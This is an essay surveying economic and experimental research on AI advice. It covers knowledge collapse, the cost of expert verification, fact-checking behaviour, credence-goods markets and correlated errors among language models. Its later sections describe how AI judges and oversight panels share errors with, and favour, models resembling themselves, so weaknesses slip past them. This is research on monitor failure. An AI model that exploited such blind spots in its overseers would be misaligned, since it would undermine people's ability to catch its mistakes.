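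The AI system in the basic model supplies only context-specific advice. When its advice is good, extra effort improves the doctor's decision less, so she puts in less. She is better off, because the effort she gives up was no longer worthwhile. But other doctors do the same, and together they add less to general knowledge. Part of that knowledge also goes out of date each period as new drugs and diseases appear. The next group of doctors inherits a smaller stock of knowledge, which makes their own effort less productive, so they also put in less.

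Whether this process stops depends on the elasticity of effort, ε, the percentage by which effort falls when the return to it falls by 1%. If ε is below 4, general knowledge settles at a lower level than before and approaches zero only as the accuracy of AI grows without limit. If ε is above 4, a community that starts with too little general knowledge loses all of it, and once AI passes a critical accuracy, every community loses it, regardless of where it started. An elasticity of 4 is high, since it means that a 10% drop in the return to effort reduces effort by about a third.

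The threshold of 4 comes from comparing how fast knowledge goes out of date with how fast people replace it when little is left. If the remaining stock is *X*, the amount lost each period is proportional to *X*². The return to effort is proportional to the square root of *X*, so effort is proportional to *X* raised to the power ε/2. Suppose replacement balances loss, and the stock then falls to a tenth of its size. The loss falls to a hundredth. If ε is 2, effort falls only to a tenth, so people replace more than they lose and the stock recovers. If ε is 6, effort falls to a thousandth and the stock keeps shrinking.

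On either side of the threshold, welfare eventually falls as AI becomes more accurate. Early improvements can raise welfare by improving decisions, but beyond some point the loss of general knowledge outweighs this benefit. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider a regulator that deliberately makes AI advice less precise. Better pooling of what people learn raises welfare without making the advice worse, but the protection it gives against collapse grows slowly. In very large communities, the critical accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of people who share knowledge, so it roughly doubles when that number rises from a thousand to a million.

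These results are severe because they depend on the assumption that context-specific advice is worthless without general knowledge. But a patient benefits from being told correctly that she can take pantoprazole, even if she knows no pharmacology. If much AI advice is like this, people could lose general knowledge and still make good decisions while the advice is right, but they would be less able to notice when it was wrong.

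### Why the collapse may not happen

Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate the elasticity ε. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, consider this the central gap and expect the elasticity to differ between occupations. Licensing, liability and reputation give doctors and lawyers reasons to keep learning even when a machine answers well. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar point about minimum years of medical training. Kallel and El Louadi propose to measure the response by comparing teams that receive AI assistants at different times. But they define elasticity as the response of effort to AI accuracy, whereas the threshold of 4 applies to the response of effort to the return on effort. Their study could therefore find that people contribute less when AI improves and still not show whether a trap exists. It would also capture only the short-run response,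 while the collapse depends on what people do over many years.

AI may also add to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists. Acemoglu and colleagues partly address this objection in an extension where AI adds a fixed amount of new knowledge in every period. General knowledge then never falls to zero, though more accurate advice still reduces it. Kallel and El Louadi instead consider a contribution that grows as AI becomes more accurate, so general knowledge could rise even though people make less effort. The more realistic case probably varies by field. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to create real knowledge mainly where a machine can test the result, as in games and formal proofs.

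The time AI saves may also go to harder problems. A doctor who no longer looks up routine interactions could investigate unusual cases and publish them. Kallel and El Louadi argue that the mechanism would fail if people did this systematically. They cite studies in which AI made customer-support staff and writers more productive, but those studies did not measure what the workers added to public knowledge. The decline in questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other in public, suggests that people contribute less, although they may be working through the same problems in private.

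Acemoglu and colleagues let people partly separate learning for themselves from contributing to the common stock of knowledge, which makes a trap less likely. If cutting effort to a quarter only halves a person's public contribution, the threshold for ε rises from 4 to 8.

The model also has no overlapping generations. Everyone in it is alike, lives for one period and learns only to solve her own problem. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that real communities include older experts whose main work is to preserve knowledge and pass it on. She compares them to grandmothers, who in every human population anthropologists have studied remain productive long after their childbearing years and help keep their dependents alive. The senior physicians who countersign replies at the Hannover drug information centre do this kind of work. They don't need the answers for their own patients,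 so good AI advice does not remove their reason for making the effort.

Robbins is right that even a small steady contribution from such people would rule out a total loss of knowledge, because it affects the equations in the same way as the fixed contribution from AI. The stock could still shrink a great deal. The argument also assumes a continuing supply of older experts, who all have to start as beginners.

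### Where the next checkers come from

Catalini and colleagues expect that supply to shrink. They compare two costs for every task:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until errors show ÷ expert's experience

A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than paying a person, but it can check the result only when the cost of checking is within its budget. A short piece of code meets both conditions, since its errors often appear as soon as someone runs it. Advice on a long cancer treatment may be just as cheap to produce, but its errors can take years to appear. The cost of automation falls as computing power grows, while the cost of checking depends on human experience, which grows slowly and can decline. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect more tasks to become cheap to automate but too expensive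 to check. They think firms will often automate these tasks anyway, because much of the harm falls on other people.

The verification formula overstates the cost of some checks. It multiplies the expert's wage by the full time until errors show, on the grounds that she remains liable throughout. But the Hannover staff did not have to wait to see what happened to the leukaemia patient, because earlier studies had measured how acid reducers affect such drugs. A long wait for feedback makes a check expensive mainly when nobody has studied a similar case.

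Experience comes from practice. In the simpler version of the model it grows with the time spent on routine work and simulated cases, and a fixed fraction of it fades each year. It settles where

experience = (routine work + simulated practice) ÷ fraction lost per year

Suppose pharmacists spend 40% of their time looking up drug interactions and 10% on practice cases, and lose a tenth of their experience each year. Their experience settles at 5 units. If AI takes over three-quarters of the lookups, their experience eventually falls to 2 units, and every check costs two and a half times as much at the same wage. Pharmacists could prevent this by raising their practice time from 10% to 40%. If an hour of practice teaches only half as much as an hour of real work, they would need 70%, which leaves little time for checking. Catalini and colleagues call this loss of experience the missing junior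 loop, because juniors become experts by doing the routine work that AI takes over. They think AI could also remedy this by generating realistic practice cases.

The model assumes that routine work disappears as AI improves, so it is not evidence that this is happening. It also leaves out what people learn by checking. If the Hannover resident checked a chatbot's answers and a senior physician corrected her work, she would presumably learn much of what she learns now. Her training would suffer more if the hospital sent the chatbot's answers straight to the senior physician because that was faster.

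Experts may also earn less from their expertise. When an expert corrects an AI system's mistake, the correction becomes training data, which reduces the need for her next time. Catalini and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma. Experts as a group would do better to withhold their corrections, but an expert who withholds hers loses the fee to a competitor, whose corrections train the system anyway.

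Scarcity works in the other direction, because if experience becomes the limit on what firms can safely automate, the remaining experts should be able to charge more, and higher pay should draw people into training. Catalini and colleagues accept that experts' wages may rise, but they hold the wage fixed in their core model, so the model cannot show which effect is stronger. Even high wages may not attract enough trainees, since someone who starts training has to guess whether AI will have caught up by the time they finish. An employer that pays for a trainee's practice may also lose them to a competitor that paid nothing, so each employer has a reason to leave training to others, even if all of them will need checkers in ten years.

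## Laboratory experiments on who checks and whether users can judge an answer

The volunteer's dilemma predicts that people check less when somebody else might do it for them. *Perceived social presence reduces fact-checking* (Jun, Meng and Johar, 2017) reports eight online experiments on whether people check less when others merely seem to be around. In the first, 175 people logged on to a mock news website and read 36 headlines, one of which claimed that scientists had officially declared the Great Barrier Reef dead. They could mark each headline as true or false, or flag it for fact-checking. According to Pacific Standard's *Why Facebook Is Fertile Ground for Fake News*, they earned points for correct answers, which the researchers converted into small sums of money. About half the participants saw only their own username on the screen, while the others also saw the names of 102 people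 who were supposedly logged on.

Participants who saw other people's names on the screen flagged fewer headlines. Columbia Business School, where the three researchers worked, puts the average reduction at 35%. The later experiments had up to 385 participants each. The presence of others did not seem to change what people believed. Democrats were more likely to accept statements by liberal candidates, and Republicans were more likely to accept those by a conservative one, but people still flagged fewer political statements when others were present than when they were alone. In an experiment with 371 people, participants flagged fewer headlines when the headlines were laid out as Facebook posts, whether or not other names were on the screen.

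### Why people flagged less in company

Participants may have been free-riding, or trying less hard because they were in a group, which psychologists call social loafing. They may have followed a social norm of taking other people's word. Or being in a crowd may make people feel safe and therefore less vigilant.

The evidence is mostly against calculated free-riding. Reeves (2017), in *Fake News Finds Fertile Ground Online*, reports that flagging fell even when the researchers told participants that they would work and earn money independently. In another experiment, described by HealthDay (2017), the other users were logged on but were not reading the same headlines, so participants could not rely on them to check. The reduction is also much smaller than in the volunteer's dilemma, where a doctor who would always check when alone did so less than 2% of the time in a group of 100. Participants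 may still have acted out of a habit of leaving things to others, and Johar told HealthDay that a sense of this kind perhaps played a part.

Two changes made people in groups check more. Those who had done exercises meant to make them vigilant flagged nearly twice as many statements as those who had not. Participants told that the group would see their flags flagged 18% of statements, against 11% for those who thought their flags were anonymous. The first result favours the explanation that people lower their guard in groups, though Reeves describes one such exercise as a reminder of duties and obligations, which might also have made people feel responsible. The second fits all three explanations. People who get credit for flagging benefit personally, but being watched can also make them more careful or change what they think the group expects.

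A 35% drop does little damage when a crowd reads the same headline, because somebody will probably still flag it unless everyone overlooks the same thing. A chatbot's answer often reaches only one person, and if she doesn't check it, nobody else will. It is unclear whether she would feel that others are present, since a chat window shows no other users. The Facebook result suggests that a familiar format can be enough to make people less vigilant, but the experiments did not include a chatbot.

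Flagging also took only a click and left the checking to someone else. The experiments therefore measured how often people ask for a check, which is easier than doing one.

No other team appears to have published a direct replication. *Mobilizing the bystanders*, a study of why social media users report harmful content, describes mixed results from related work. Older studies found that the presence of other users made people less willing to report harassment or flag uncivil comments, but newer ones found that visible moderators and norms in favour of reporting made them more willing. In *The Social Media Context Interferes with Truth Discernment*, Epstein, Sirlin and colleagues (2023) had 3,157 Americans judge headlines about Covid and politics. Those who also had to say whether they would share each headline were worse at telling true from false. This study measured people's judgment, which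 the names on the screen did not seem to affect in the earlier experiments.

The 35% figure may also shrink in a replication. *A 'Nudge' May Not Be Enough to Counter Fake News Online*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an attempt to replicate a different finding, that a short cue helps people tell real news from fake. The first stage found no effect, and a larger second stage found an effect about half the size of the original.

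*The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior* reports an experiment in which some participants could look up fact-checks of news items on subjects such as the national debt and environmental regulation. How they were paid made no significant difference to how often they did so, although they checked some items much more often than others. If free-riding were the main obstacle, paying people for accuracy should make them check more. Payments in such experiments are small, so a hospital that stood to lose a lawsuit might respond differently. But people seem to decide whether to check partly by what catches their attention, which the economic models leave out.

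### Goods that a buyer cannot judge

Checking more often helps only if people can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge them. Clothes are a search good because a buyer can inspect them before paying, while wine is an experience good because she has to drink it to judge it. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, which buyers cannot fully judge even after using them. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, identify two ways economists use the term. In one, the buyer can tell whether her problem is fixed but not what treatment it required, as with a car repair. In the other, she knows what she wants but cannot tell whether she got it, as with organic food.

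Many AI answers fit the second meaning. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, observes that users can see a system's price, speed and interface but often not its reliability, even after using it. A fluent answer may contain invented citations, and a program may fail only in unusual cases. The paper also cites an experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which people could regard an algorithm's advice as a credence good even after using it repeatedly. Other AI output, such as a recipe or a program that crashes at once, is easier to judge and is an experience good.

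Using a system for a long time does not necessarily reveal how often it is wrong. Suppose one chatbot gets 10% of answers wrong, but its errors are so plausible that a user notices only one in ten. Another gets 2% wrong, and the user notices half. She sees one error per hundred answers from each, so they seem equally accurate, though the first makes five times as many mistakes.

Knowledge seems to protect buyers. Dulleck and colleagues mention a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Doctors' families know when to refuse an operation, though they may also be healthier.

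### Checking headlines with ChatGPT

Users who cannot judge a claim can ask an AI system about it. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested whether this helps. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them false. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. One group saw only the headlines, another also saw fact-checks by people, a third also saw ChatGPT 3.5's reply about each headline, and a fourth could click a button to reveal that reply.

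The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. Someone who believes 60% of the true headlines and 30% of the false ones scores 30 points. Human fact-checks raised the average score by 18 points. ChatGPT's checks lowered it by 4.5 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| ChatGPT's verdict | 20 true headlines | 20 false headlines |
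|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

ChatGPT was good at spotting false headlines, but it did not help participants. The human checks worked mainly by raising belief in true headlines and hardly changed belief in false ones. ChatGPT confirmed only three true headlines, so it gave participants little of what had helped the other group. ChatGPT 3.5 is now several generations old, and a current system that can search the news would probably confirm many more, so the overall result may well not hold for such a system.

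People's responses to bad verdicts are less likely to have changed. Belief in a true headline fell by 13 points when ChatGPT called it false, and belief in a false headline rose by 9 points when ChatGPT gave an unsure verdict. In its unsure replies, ChatGPT often wrote that the event was possible but that it had no information, and readers may have taken "possible" as mild support. A warning that an answer is uncertain can therefore mislead. In this set, 13 of the 15 headlines with an unsure verdict were true, so the verdict was a sign that a headline was probably true, but only someone with the record of ChatGPT's verdicts could have known that.

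People in the fourth group opened the reply for slightly more than half the headlines on average. About half of them opened nearly all the replies, 37 out of 40, and the rest opened seven or eight. Almost half the participants therefore mostly skipped a check that was free and one click away. Those who opened a reply were also more likely to believe false headlines, including ones that ChatGPT had correctly called false. However, they chose which replies to open, and may have picked headlines they already found believable.

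Experts can measure how often chatbots are wrong, as the two who rated health chatbots for the BMJ Open study did. No patient could have worked this out from her own conversations. But the error rate is an average over other people's questions, so a patient can use it to decide how wary to be, not to tell whether a particular answer is wrong.

### What sellers do when buyers cannot judge

Dulleck and colleagues built a market of this kind in the laboratory with 936 students. A buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be minor or serious. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 points and solves only minor problems, while an expensive one costs 6 points and solves both kinds. Treatment is worth 10 points to the buyer if it solves the problem and nothing otherwise. The seller posts a price for each treatment, and the buyer decides whether to trade without knowing which problem he has. If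 he trades, the seller learns which problem it is, treats him and charges him. Anyone who does not trade gets 1.6 points. Each group of four buyers and four sellers played 16 rounds.

If nothing restrains a selfish seller, she gives everyone the cheap treatment and charges for the expensive one. The treatment then works half the time and is worth 5 points on average. Since prices are whole numbers and the buyer can get 1.6 points by staying out, he will pay at most 3. That leaves the seller 1 point after costs, less than she would get by not trading, so the market should collapse.

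The researchers switched four conditions on and off in every combination:

- Liability: the seller has to solve the problem.
- Verifiability: the buyer can see which treatment he received, so the seller can charge only for that one.
- Reputation: buyers recognise sellers they have dealt with before.
- Competition: buyers compare the prices of all four sellers and choose one.

The table gives the share of the possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers achieved together.

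| | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation | Competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither liability nor verifiability | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Liability and verifiability | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Liability made by far the largest difference. Without any of the four conditions, sellers gave the cheap treatment to 53% of the buyers who needed the expensive one, and buyers earned about 1 point per round, less than they would have earned by staying out of the market. Competition by itself increased trade from 45% of cases to 73% and cut prices by almost 2 points, but sellers then gave the cheap treatment to 73% of the buyers who needed the expensive one. Once liability was in place, competition more than doubled buyers' earnings.

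In theory, verifiability should have worked as well as liability. A seller who charges 6 for the cheap treatment and 10 for the expensive one earns 4 points either way and has no reason to cheat. But sellers hardly ever set such prices. They most often chose 6 and 8, which rewarded cheating because they earned 4 points on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one. These prices may have looked fairer, since with an honest seller they give each side 3 points on average, whereas 6 and 10 give the seller 4 and the buyer only 2.

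With no restraints, more than a quarter of sellers always gave the cheap treatment, but about as many passed up the reward and gave every buyer the right one. Their behavior may partly explain why the market shrank but did not collapse.

The participants were students who played for an hour and a half, earned €14 on average and gained at most €1 by cheating a buyer. They had no licence to lose and no patients they would meet again. The 18% in the first cell is therefore a poor estimate of how real doctors or mechanics behave. The comparisons between cells are more reliable, because similar students faced the same costs and payoffs under different rules. Testing whether changing the rules has a similar effect on professionals would take a field experiment, like the later one with pollution auditors in India.

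### From the laboratory to AI companies

A company that disclaims liability for its chatbot's answers is like the sellers in the first row of the table. Telling users which of its models wrote an answer would move the company to the second row, because verifiability in this experiment means only that the buyer knows what he received, not whether it was what he needed.

AI users may be worse off than the student buyers in the experiment, who saw their earnings after every round and could tell when a treatment had failed. In the markets without liability, buyers bought again 57% of the time after a treatment that worked and 32% of the time after getting the cheap treatment for a serious problem. A chatbot user who never discovers an error has no reason to leave, so reputation should restrain an AI company even less than it restrained the sellers.

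The companies are also in a different position from the sellers, who knew exactly what each buyer needed. An AI company usually doesn't know which of its answers are wrong. It chooses how much to spend on making all of them more reliable, and Zhang and colleagues model that choice for two competing firms. A reliable model saves the average user *v* in errors, but it is slower, which costs her *l*, and each user costs the firm an extra *c* to serve. The firm can pay for a truthful certificate of reliability, but only a fraction λ of users understand it. If both firms start with the cheap model, one of them can gain from switching only if

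λ × *v* − *l* > *c*

whereas users and firms together gain, before fixed costs, if *v* − *l* > *c*. Suppose the reliable model saves the average user $10, its slowness costs her $1, and it costs the firm an extra $3. It is then worth $6 more than it costs. If 30% of users understand the certificate, though, users on average value the better model at only $2 more than the cheap one, and the firm does not recover its $3. More than 40% would have to understand it, and the firm would still have to cover the certificate and the fixed cost of developing the model.

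Zhang and colleagues compare three remedies. Standard certificates would raise the share of users who understand them. Minimum standards would remove the unreliable system altogether, which suits medicine better than casual uses where speed matters more. Liability makes errors expensive for the firm whether or not users notice quality when they buy. Results from both the model and the experiment support liability as a way to make unreliable systems less profitable.

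But liability in the laboratory was automatic. The rules prevented sellers from leaving a problem unsolved, so buyers never had to find or prove a fault. A patient who wants compensation for a chatbot's wrong dose has to discover that it was wrong and show that it harmed her, and with a credence good she may never manage either. She would need someone with the skill and access to check the answer for her. Making AI companies liable would therefore increase the demand for independent checkers.

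## Tests of whether AI checkers make the same mistakes

A user who cannot judge a chatbot's answer can ask a second chatbot to check it. AI developers do this on a large scale, using one language model as a "judge" of another's output. The check is less useful the more often both models are wrong about the same items.

Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of errors. If they miss them independently, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. In general, when each checker misses a share *p* of errors, the share that both miss is

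*p*² + ρ × *p*(1 − *p*)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both checkers miss exactly the same errors. With a correlation of 0.6, both miss 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 6.4%. Out of 1,000 errors, the first checker catches 900 and leaves 100. An independent second checker would catch 90 of those, but this one catches only 36. If both charge the same fee, each error the second one catches costs 25 times as much as each error the first one caught.

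Adding more checkers of the same kind hardly helps. For estimating an average error rate, *n* checkers with correlation ρ provide about as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten checkers with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that above 1.7.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly using their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions both answered wrongly and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

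On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. A second model that also gets the question wrong is therefore more likely to confirm the first model's answer than to contradict it. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where 349 models answered 12,032 questions and most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. The 60% cannot be used as the correlation in the formula above, because it does not measure how often both models are wrong.

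Models from the same company agreed more often on their errors, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. A shared architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 points more often. Someone who picks the best model from each of two companies may therefore get less variety than they expect.

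These shared errors distort the grades that models give one another. Kim and colleagues had the most accurate model from each company grade the others by comparing their answers with its own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it counted a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong.

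Using a judge from another company does not remove this bias. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. The 39 models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which gave an independent measure of accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although their multiple-choice scores were 41% and 51%. All nine judges gave higher grades to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The effect was generally weaker for larger judges.

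### Panels of newer models

The models in both studies are now old, but newer ones also share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three models from different companies. Each model chose the better response in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test set with known answers. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

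The researchers also tested three of Google's Gemini models and five smaller open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

| Panel | Average accuracy of a member | Average error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
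| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Adding the weak models to the six strong ones doubled the equivalent number of judges and slightly improved the majority vote. But the three best models did even better on their own, so a panel with more varied errors is not always more accurate. On a second test set about the safety of responses, the three best models averaged only 71% accuracy, and the mixed panel had the most accurate majority vote, 71.3% against 68.0%.

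In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 items, the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct label. The nine models together provided as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Human annotators were equivalent to 5.8 independent judges, but this comparison favors them because a mistake shared by most of the 100 people would be counted as correct.

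Other tasks show much less overlap. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 check long pieces of work against lists of requirements. Their errors overlapped by 16% on average for research reports and 21% for coding tasks. If overlap means the share of two models' combined errors that both made, and each model was wrong 10% of the time, 21% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.27. GPT-5.4 was strict about code and often treated optional conditions as requirements. Models may differ more when they have to decide how strictly to apply a rule than when they all face the same tempting wrong answer in a multiple-choice question.

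### Forecasts by models and by people

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, whose outcomes were already known. A model's error was its predicted probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs. The models may have learned some of the outcomes in training, but leaving out the 27% of questions where this seemed likely barely changed the result.

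These correlations exaggerate how much the models have in common. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1, because each outcome would give both the same error. All three models also overestimated the probability of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is clearer evidence of a shared bias.

In the second part of the study, Spiro tested whether such biases had reached human forecasters. He compared the Metaculus community's forecasts from before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, with its forecasts from after the following January, on 179 questions that were open in both periods. The community had moved slightly towards the models' predictions. But those predictions and the community's later forecasts were both closer to the truth than its earlier ones, and once Spiro allowed for this, he found no significant shift towards the models.

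The test was too small to settle the question, since it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. The models it used were also released well after the period it covered. Metaculus forecasters were much more accurate than any of the three models, so the forecasters had little reason to copy them. People who know less about a subject might copy more, and so might users of newer models.

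### The baseline objection

Two checkers can miss the same errors without sharing a flaw. Suppose one error in five is subtle, and each checker misses half of the subtle errors and none of the obvious ones. Each then misses 10% of all errors. If chance alone decides which subtle errors each one misses, both will miss the same 5% of all errors, a correlation of 0.44 between their misses. The formula at the start of this section gives 1% as the baseline for unrelated checkers, which is right only if all errors are equally hard to find.

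Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise this objection to the studies by Kim, Goel and their colleagues. Nikhil Garg also worked on the Helm study, one of those they criticise. They reanalyse the leaderboard data with a method from educational testing, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then predicts how often two unrelated models would agree. The method treats each answer option as a separate item, so it can also allow for especially tempting wrong options. With difficulty included, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than predicted.

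But the difficulty estimates come from the same models' answers. If every model has learned the same false fact about a drug, they will all get a question about it wrong, and the method will classify that question as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed to have almost no excess agreement. It reappeared as they added models from other companies, because some questions that had looked hard were hard mainly for OpenAI's models. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, so no statistical test can identify a shared flaw without some prior judgment about what unrelated models would have in common.

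The 60% figure from Helm is still correct as a description, but its cause is undecided. The Hugging Face data give firmer evidence of shared flaws. The models there fell into two groups, seemingly by developer, and neither overall accuracy nor the type of question explained the split. This fits the finding that models from the same company agree more often. The finding of biased grades also holds, since both studies compared the grades with known accuracy. A judge that passes a wrong answer because it made the same mistake does the same damage whether they share the mistake because the question was hard or because both models learned from the same text.

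Two of the newer studies measured difficulty using sources outside the panel. Kohli used disagreement among the 100 people, which explained only 7% of the gap between the models' majority vote and what independent voting would achieve, or 14% when the items were divided more finely. Hossain and colleagues used the errors of the small open-weight models, and adjusting for this hardly changed the correlation among the strong models on RewardBench. Neither measure captures everything that makes a question hard for a strong model, but both results make it less likely that difficulty alone explains the shared mistakes.

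A hospital that buys two checkers misses 5% of errors whether those errors are merely subtle or come from a false belief that all such models share. But a third checker of the same quality would find half of the remaining errors if they are subtle, and none if they come from a shared belief. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes four science questions out of 198 on which every model in its panel gave the same wrong answer because of a shared convention or assumption. On one question, all the models reported a heat of formation per mole because that is the usual practice. A checker that looks for disagreement will never flag such errors.

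### When a summary repeats the AI's mistake

Kuhle, whose model of scarce attention also lets readers ask an AI for the majority view of a literature, calculates when shared errors take over that view. A share *s* of the papers on a yes-or-no question simply adopt one AI system's answer. The authors of the rest work independently, and each is right with probability *q*. If the AI is wrong, the correct papers make up *q*(1 − *s*) of the literature. In a large literature they remain the majority only if

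*s* < 1 − 1/(2*q*)

For *q* = 0.8, the limit is 37.5%. Suppose 300 of 1,000 papers copy an AI that is wrong. Then 560 of the other 700 are right, so the summary is right. If 400 copy it, only 480 papers are right, and the summary gives the AI's wrong answer even though most authors worked independently.

If writing takes less effort, a field can pass this limit even if authors' honesty doesn't change. Suppose a tenth of authors copy the AI, and independent work initially takes as much effort as writing. Copiers produce more papers each because they skip the independent work, and in Kuhle's model they write 18% of the literature. If the effort of writing falls to a tenth while independent work takes as much as before, their share rises to 55%.

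An AI referee lowers the limit further if it tends to reject papers that contradict its own answer. If it accepts a share *r* of them, the limit becomes 1 − 1/(*q*(1 + *r*)), which is 17% for *q* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.5. With the same *q*, the limit reaches zero at *r* = 0.25. In that case, if the AI is wrong and nobody copies it, 800 of 1,000 papers contradict it and 200 agree. The referee accepts 200 of the papers that contradict it and all 200 that agree, so the published literature is evenly split. A summary that also covers unrefereed preprints avoids this filter and restores the limit to 37.5%, but no rule for accepting papers can raise it above that.

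The result depends on the summary being based on a count of papers. If the method of summarising could identify a sound refutation, one would be enough, since a refutation is close to a best-shot good. The model also assumes that independent authors never share errors, although human analysts often start from the same assumptions. If the independent authors do too, the AI needs fewer copies to make the summary wrong.

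### One source for everyone or several specialised ones

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system that trains on a weighted average of everyone's beliefs and feeds the result back to them. Each person starts with one piece of imperfect evidence, then repeatedly averages her belief with those of the people she listens to. The best outcome would give each person's original evidence equal weight.

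If the system retrains quickly, it learns from beliefs that it has just shaped, and the views of a well-connected group can be counted many times. Some ways of weighting the training data improve learning across a range of plausible communities if the system updates slowly enough, but past a certain speed practically none do.

The researchers then consider two groups, each informed about a different topic, such as pharmacists who know about drug interactions and surgeons who know about operations. Two local systems, each trained on the group that knows its topic, always improve learning compared with having no AI. Replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic, because the one weight it gives pharmacists cannot suit both drugs and surgery.

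The result does not show that a global system is worse overall, because learning on the other topic may improve. It also holds only if that system uses the same weights for every topic. A general chatbot that relied mainly on pharmacists for drug questions and on surgeons for surgery could avoid the problem. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) similarly argues that in hiring, a single shared system can combine many algorithms and do at least as well as firms that each use their own. In its simulations, such a combined system performed best, separate systems were a close second, and one ordinary system shared by all firms did worse. A community seems to need varied evidence, which can come through one product or several.

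### Building checkers that fail differently

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether a developer with a single dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. When failures come from random choices during training, retraining on the same data with new random choices makes a joint failure much less likely for certain learning methods. Retraining cannot help when models fail because the data contain nothing about the case.

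Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a certain condition. A dataset of 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of including nobody with it, and every model trained on that dataset may then make the same mistake. With 5,000 patients, the chance falls below 1%. Models trained on independently collected datasets fail independently, so if each of two such models has a 10% chance of failing on a case, both fail 1% of the time.

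New data are expensive, so some researchers vary the method of checking instead. *Theoria* (2026) rewrites an argument step by step so that any unstated premise shows up as an unexplained change, and compares this with two AI judges that read the argument as a whole. The errors of any two methods overlapped by 14% to 36%. At least one method was right on 87% of the problems that any of them got wrong, but that was only 13 problems, and a user would still have to work out which method to believe when they disagreed.

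A different model can also add mistakes of its own. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the strongest reviewers from another model family scored about 32% on a measure that combines finding real defects with avoiding false alarms, compared with 27% to 29% for two review methods that used only the original model. The lead over the better method could be due to chance, and weak reviewers did no better than the original model. About 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms seemed to come from their own training, most often claims that a real tool or feature did not exist. Someone has to investigate each false alarm, so a cheap and very different reviewer can take more expert time than it saves.

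## Where AI has made checking cheaper: mathematics, software and research papers

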